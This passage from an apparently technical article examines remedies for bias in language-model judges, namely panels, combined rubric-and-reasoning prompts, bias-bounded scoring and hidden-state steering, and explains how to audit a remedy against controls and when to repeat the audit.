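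Some of these apparent errors are reasonable minority views, because people often disagreed about the sentences too. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes, and on pairs of chatbot answers with a known winner it was worth 1.99. A panel is still a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best, since this one beat its average member by about 4.5 points.

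Kohli studied errors in general, not leakage. A panel reduces leakage only if its members respond differently to the cue. In the earlier test of date labels on stories, all six judges preferred the story labelled 2025, by 9 to 71 points. Choosing one of them at random for each verdict would give a shift of 28 points, three times the least affected judge's shift of 9.

A majority vote can enlarge a bias that judges share, because it reduces the random variation that partly hides the bias in each judge's choices. Suppose a label raises the chance that each of five judges picks an answer from 50% to 60%. If their votes are otherwise independent, the chance that the majority picks it rises from 50% to 68%.

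### A comparison of remedies

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine set-ups, including a plain prompt, on five judges. The main tests used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where people had picked a winner or a tie, and 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive. The paper used another 375 pairs to measure bias towards formatting, length, position and the judge's own model family. None of these is incidental context such as an author label or earlier score, so the results are only indirect evidence about leakage.

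The strongest remedy on MT-Bench combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, ran both orders of the answers, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the reference:

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
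| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

The same remedy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's by 13 on LLMBar. Ties probably explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a rule that produces more ties can raise agreement there. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. The combined remedy cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude.

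The combined remedy improved agreement without consistently reducing bias. Soumik measured formatting bias as the share of verdicts for the version with headings and bullet points minus the share for plain prose with the same content. The combined remedy raised Claude's score slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. GPT-4o had no clear length preference with the plain prompt but preferred padded answers by 28 points with the combined one. Reasoning alone lowered Claude's formatting bias to 0.49, but in Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to an earlier score. Developers therefore have to measure the specific bias a remedy is meant to fix.

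Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer models have replaced all five judges, so the recommendations will go out of date sooner than the method of comparison.

### A mathematical bound on bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method with a formal guarantee. Let D be a batch of answers and D′ the same batch after a random irrelevant change to one answer. If M gives the final list of scores, the guarantee is

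Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

The left side is the chance that the two lists of scores differ by more than a tolerance τ, and δ is the largest acceptable value for that chance. The method has three steps:

1. Make many such changes and calculate Δ, the root-mean-square change in the scores.
2. Shrink all scores towards a central value by a factor α, chosen so that αΔ√(2/δ) is less than τ.
3. Add random noise to the scores, up to a limit that depends on how much of the tolerance remains.

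The guarantee comes mostly from the second step, which multiplies the scores by α. If Δ is 0.5 points, τ is 0.5 and δ is 1%, then α must be below 0.07, so two answers that were 5 points apart end up less than 0.35 points apart. The cue's effect shrinks by the same factor as the gap between good and bad answers. Without the noise, every ranking would stay as it was, including any that the cue had reversed. Adding noise doesn't strengthen the guarantee, which holds for any amount of noise up to the limit, however small.

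Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto and report that the new scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This shows that the method preserved information, but not that it removed bias, because a method that did nothing would score 100%. The bound is useful for limiting how many points a score can move, but much less useful for choosing between answers. A pass mark would have to shrink along with the scores, so nearly the same answers would pass.

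The guarantee covers an untested cue only if that cue's root-mean-square effect is no larger than the measured one, and finding that out requires testing the cue. The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of Δ, which can be too low if the sample is small. Because D and D′ differ in only one answer, the guarantee as defined doesn't cover a note in the system prompt that shifts every score in the batch.

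Feuer and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one, Trust or Escalate, in which a judge with low confidence abstains or passes the case to a stronger model. Trust or Escalate needs human-labelled examples and handles only pairwise comparisons, but it guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the cases it judges, which is closer to what most users of a judge want.

### Acting on the judge's internal state

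With an open model, a developer can try to correct the bias inside the judge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 4,500 answers with seven kinds of cue. Four kinds only added text around the answer, such as "GPT-2:" before it or a note after it. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, to 5.38, so part of the effect may come from adding any such note.

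A language model processes text in layers, each with its own internal representation, or hidden state. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue, using answers whose scores had changed sharply. The differences pointed in a fairly consistent direction for each kind of cue. The researchers could then subtract that direction while the judge was running:

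new hidden state = hidden state − α × bias direction

This closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the distributions of cued and original scores in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of negative cue. Adding the direction to answers without a cue lowered their scores, while random directions of the same length had only about a tenth to a sixth of the effect. This is good evidence that the directions affect the score and aren't merely correlated with the bias.

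The correction is less convincing as a remedy, and Xu and colleagues present it as a way to study causes, not as a method for removing bias. The corrected scores had a rank correlation of only 0.67 to 0.83 with the original ones. Xu and colleagues corrected only answers whose scores the cue had lowered, so the results don't show how the correction would affect other answers. Each model also needs its own directions, because they transfer only partly between models. Where the cue is a separate note, deleting it fully restores the original score with no extra work.

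The hidden states may be more useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check. A simple detector based on them ranked a verdict that the cue had lowered as riskier than an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. The detector's training data did not include the three benchmarks in that test, but it did include the same kinds of cue, so the detector might miss a new kind.

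### Test the remedy against its own control

An auditor has to run both the cue and the control under the remedy. In this invented example, the remedy is a warning to ignore author labels:

| | Pass rate with filler | Pass rate with expert label | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 58% | 64% | +6 points |
| Warning | 52% | 58% | +6 points |

The warning made the judge stricter with every answer and left the leakage unchanged. Someone who compared only the labelled answers would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked, because the pass rate for those answers fell from 64% to 58%, the same rate as for unlabelled answers before the warning.

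Two numbers describe the result:

remaining leakage = cue with remedy − control with remedy

improvement = leakage without remedy − remaining leakage

The improvement needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the shift falls from 6 points to 3, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points, so the remedy may have done nothing, even though the first shift is significant and the second isn't. Grading the same answers in all four conditions usually narrows the interval. To claim that the remedy has fixed the problem, the auditor also needs to show that the remaining leakage lies inside the equivalence margin.

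The auditor should also report the excess flip rate with the remedy in place, calculated using a newly measured rerun flip rate, because a remedy can change how noisy the judge is.

The remedy also has to preserve the judge's response to real differences in quality, so the auditor should repeat the positive controls. Soumik provides a good model for this. One set of tests pairs a padded answer with a shorter one that says the same thing, and a judge without length bias should call a tie. Another pairs a full answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, and the judge should prefer the full one. A remedy that only made the judge prefer short answers would do well on the first set and badly on the second. With the plain prompt, the five judges chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. Under the combined remedy, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 88%, a difference of only three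 of 25 pairs, but enough to justify a larger test.

For an author label, the planted errors from the original audit serve the same purpose. If the remedy tells the judge to ignore notes, the auditor should also include a note the judge needs, such as one explaining a slang term. The auditor should run similar checks on instructions that tell safety classifiers to ignore documents and on training that makes reward models ignore particular features, since both can overcorrect.

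A developer who picks the best of ten remedies should test it again on new answers. The test should also include a cue that the remedy doesn't name, because a warning about earlier scores may do nothing about author labels.

### When to repeat the audit

Without a dated model name, a team can get a different judge without changing anything. Soumik, for example, called GPT-4o and the Gemini models by general names, which providers can redirect to a newer version. A reasonable schedule would be:

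| What happened | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | The whole audit, including the noise measurement and the test of each remedy |
| New prompt wording, temperature or parser | The whole audit, on fewer items if the margin allows |
| New data field, retrieval step or revision loop | Inspection of the full request, then a test of every new field |
| New kind of question or answer | The existing tests, on a sample of the new material |
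| No known change | A weekly check on fixed prompts, and the whole audit every few months |

The weekly check can use just 200 control prompts. The team saves the judge's verdicts on them and resends the same prompts each week. With a rerun flip rate of 7%, about 14 verdicts should differ from the saved ones, and 22 or more would differ by chance about once a year. A count that high is a reason to resend the prompts and, if it recurs, to repeat the audit. The check can detect a change in the judge, but finding out whether its leakage has changed requires comparing cue and control prompts.
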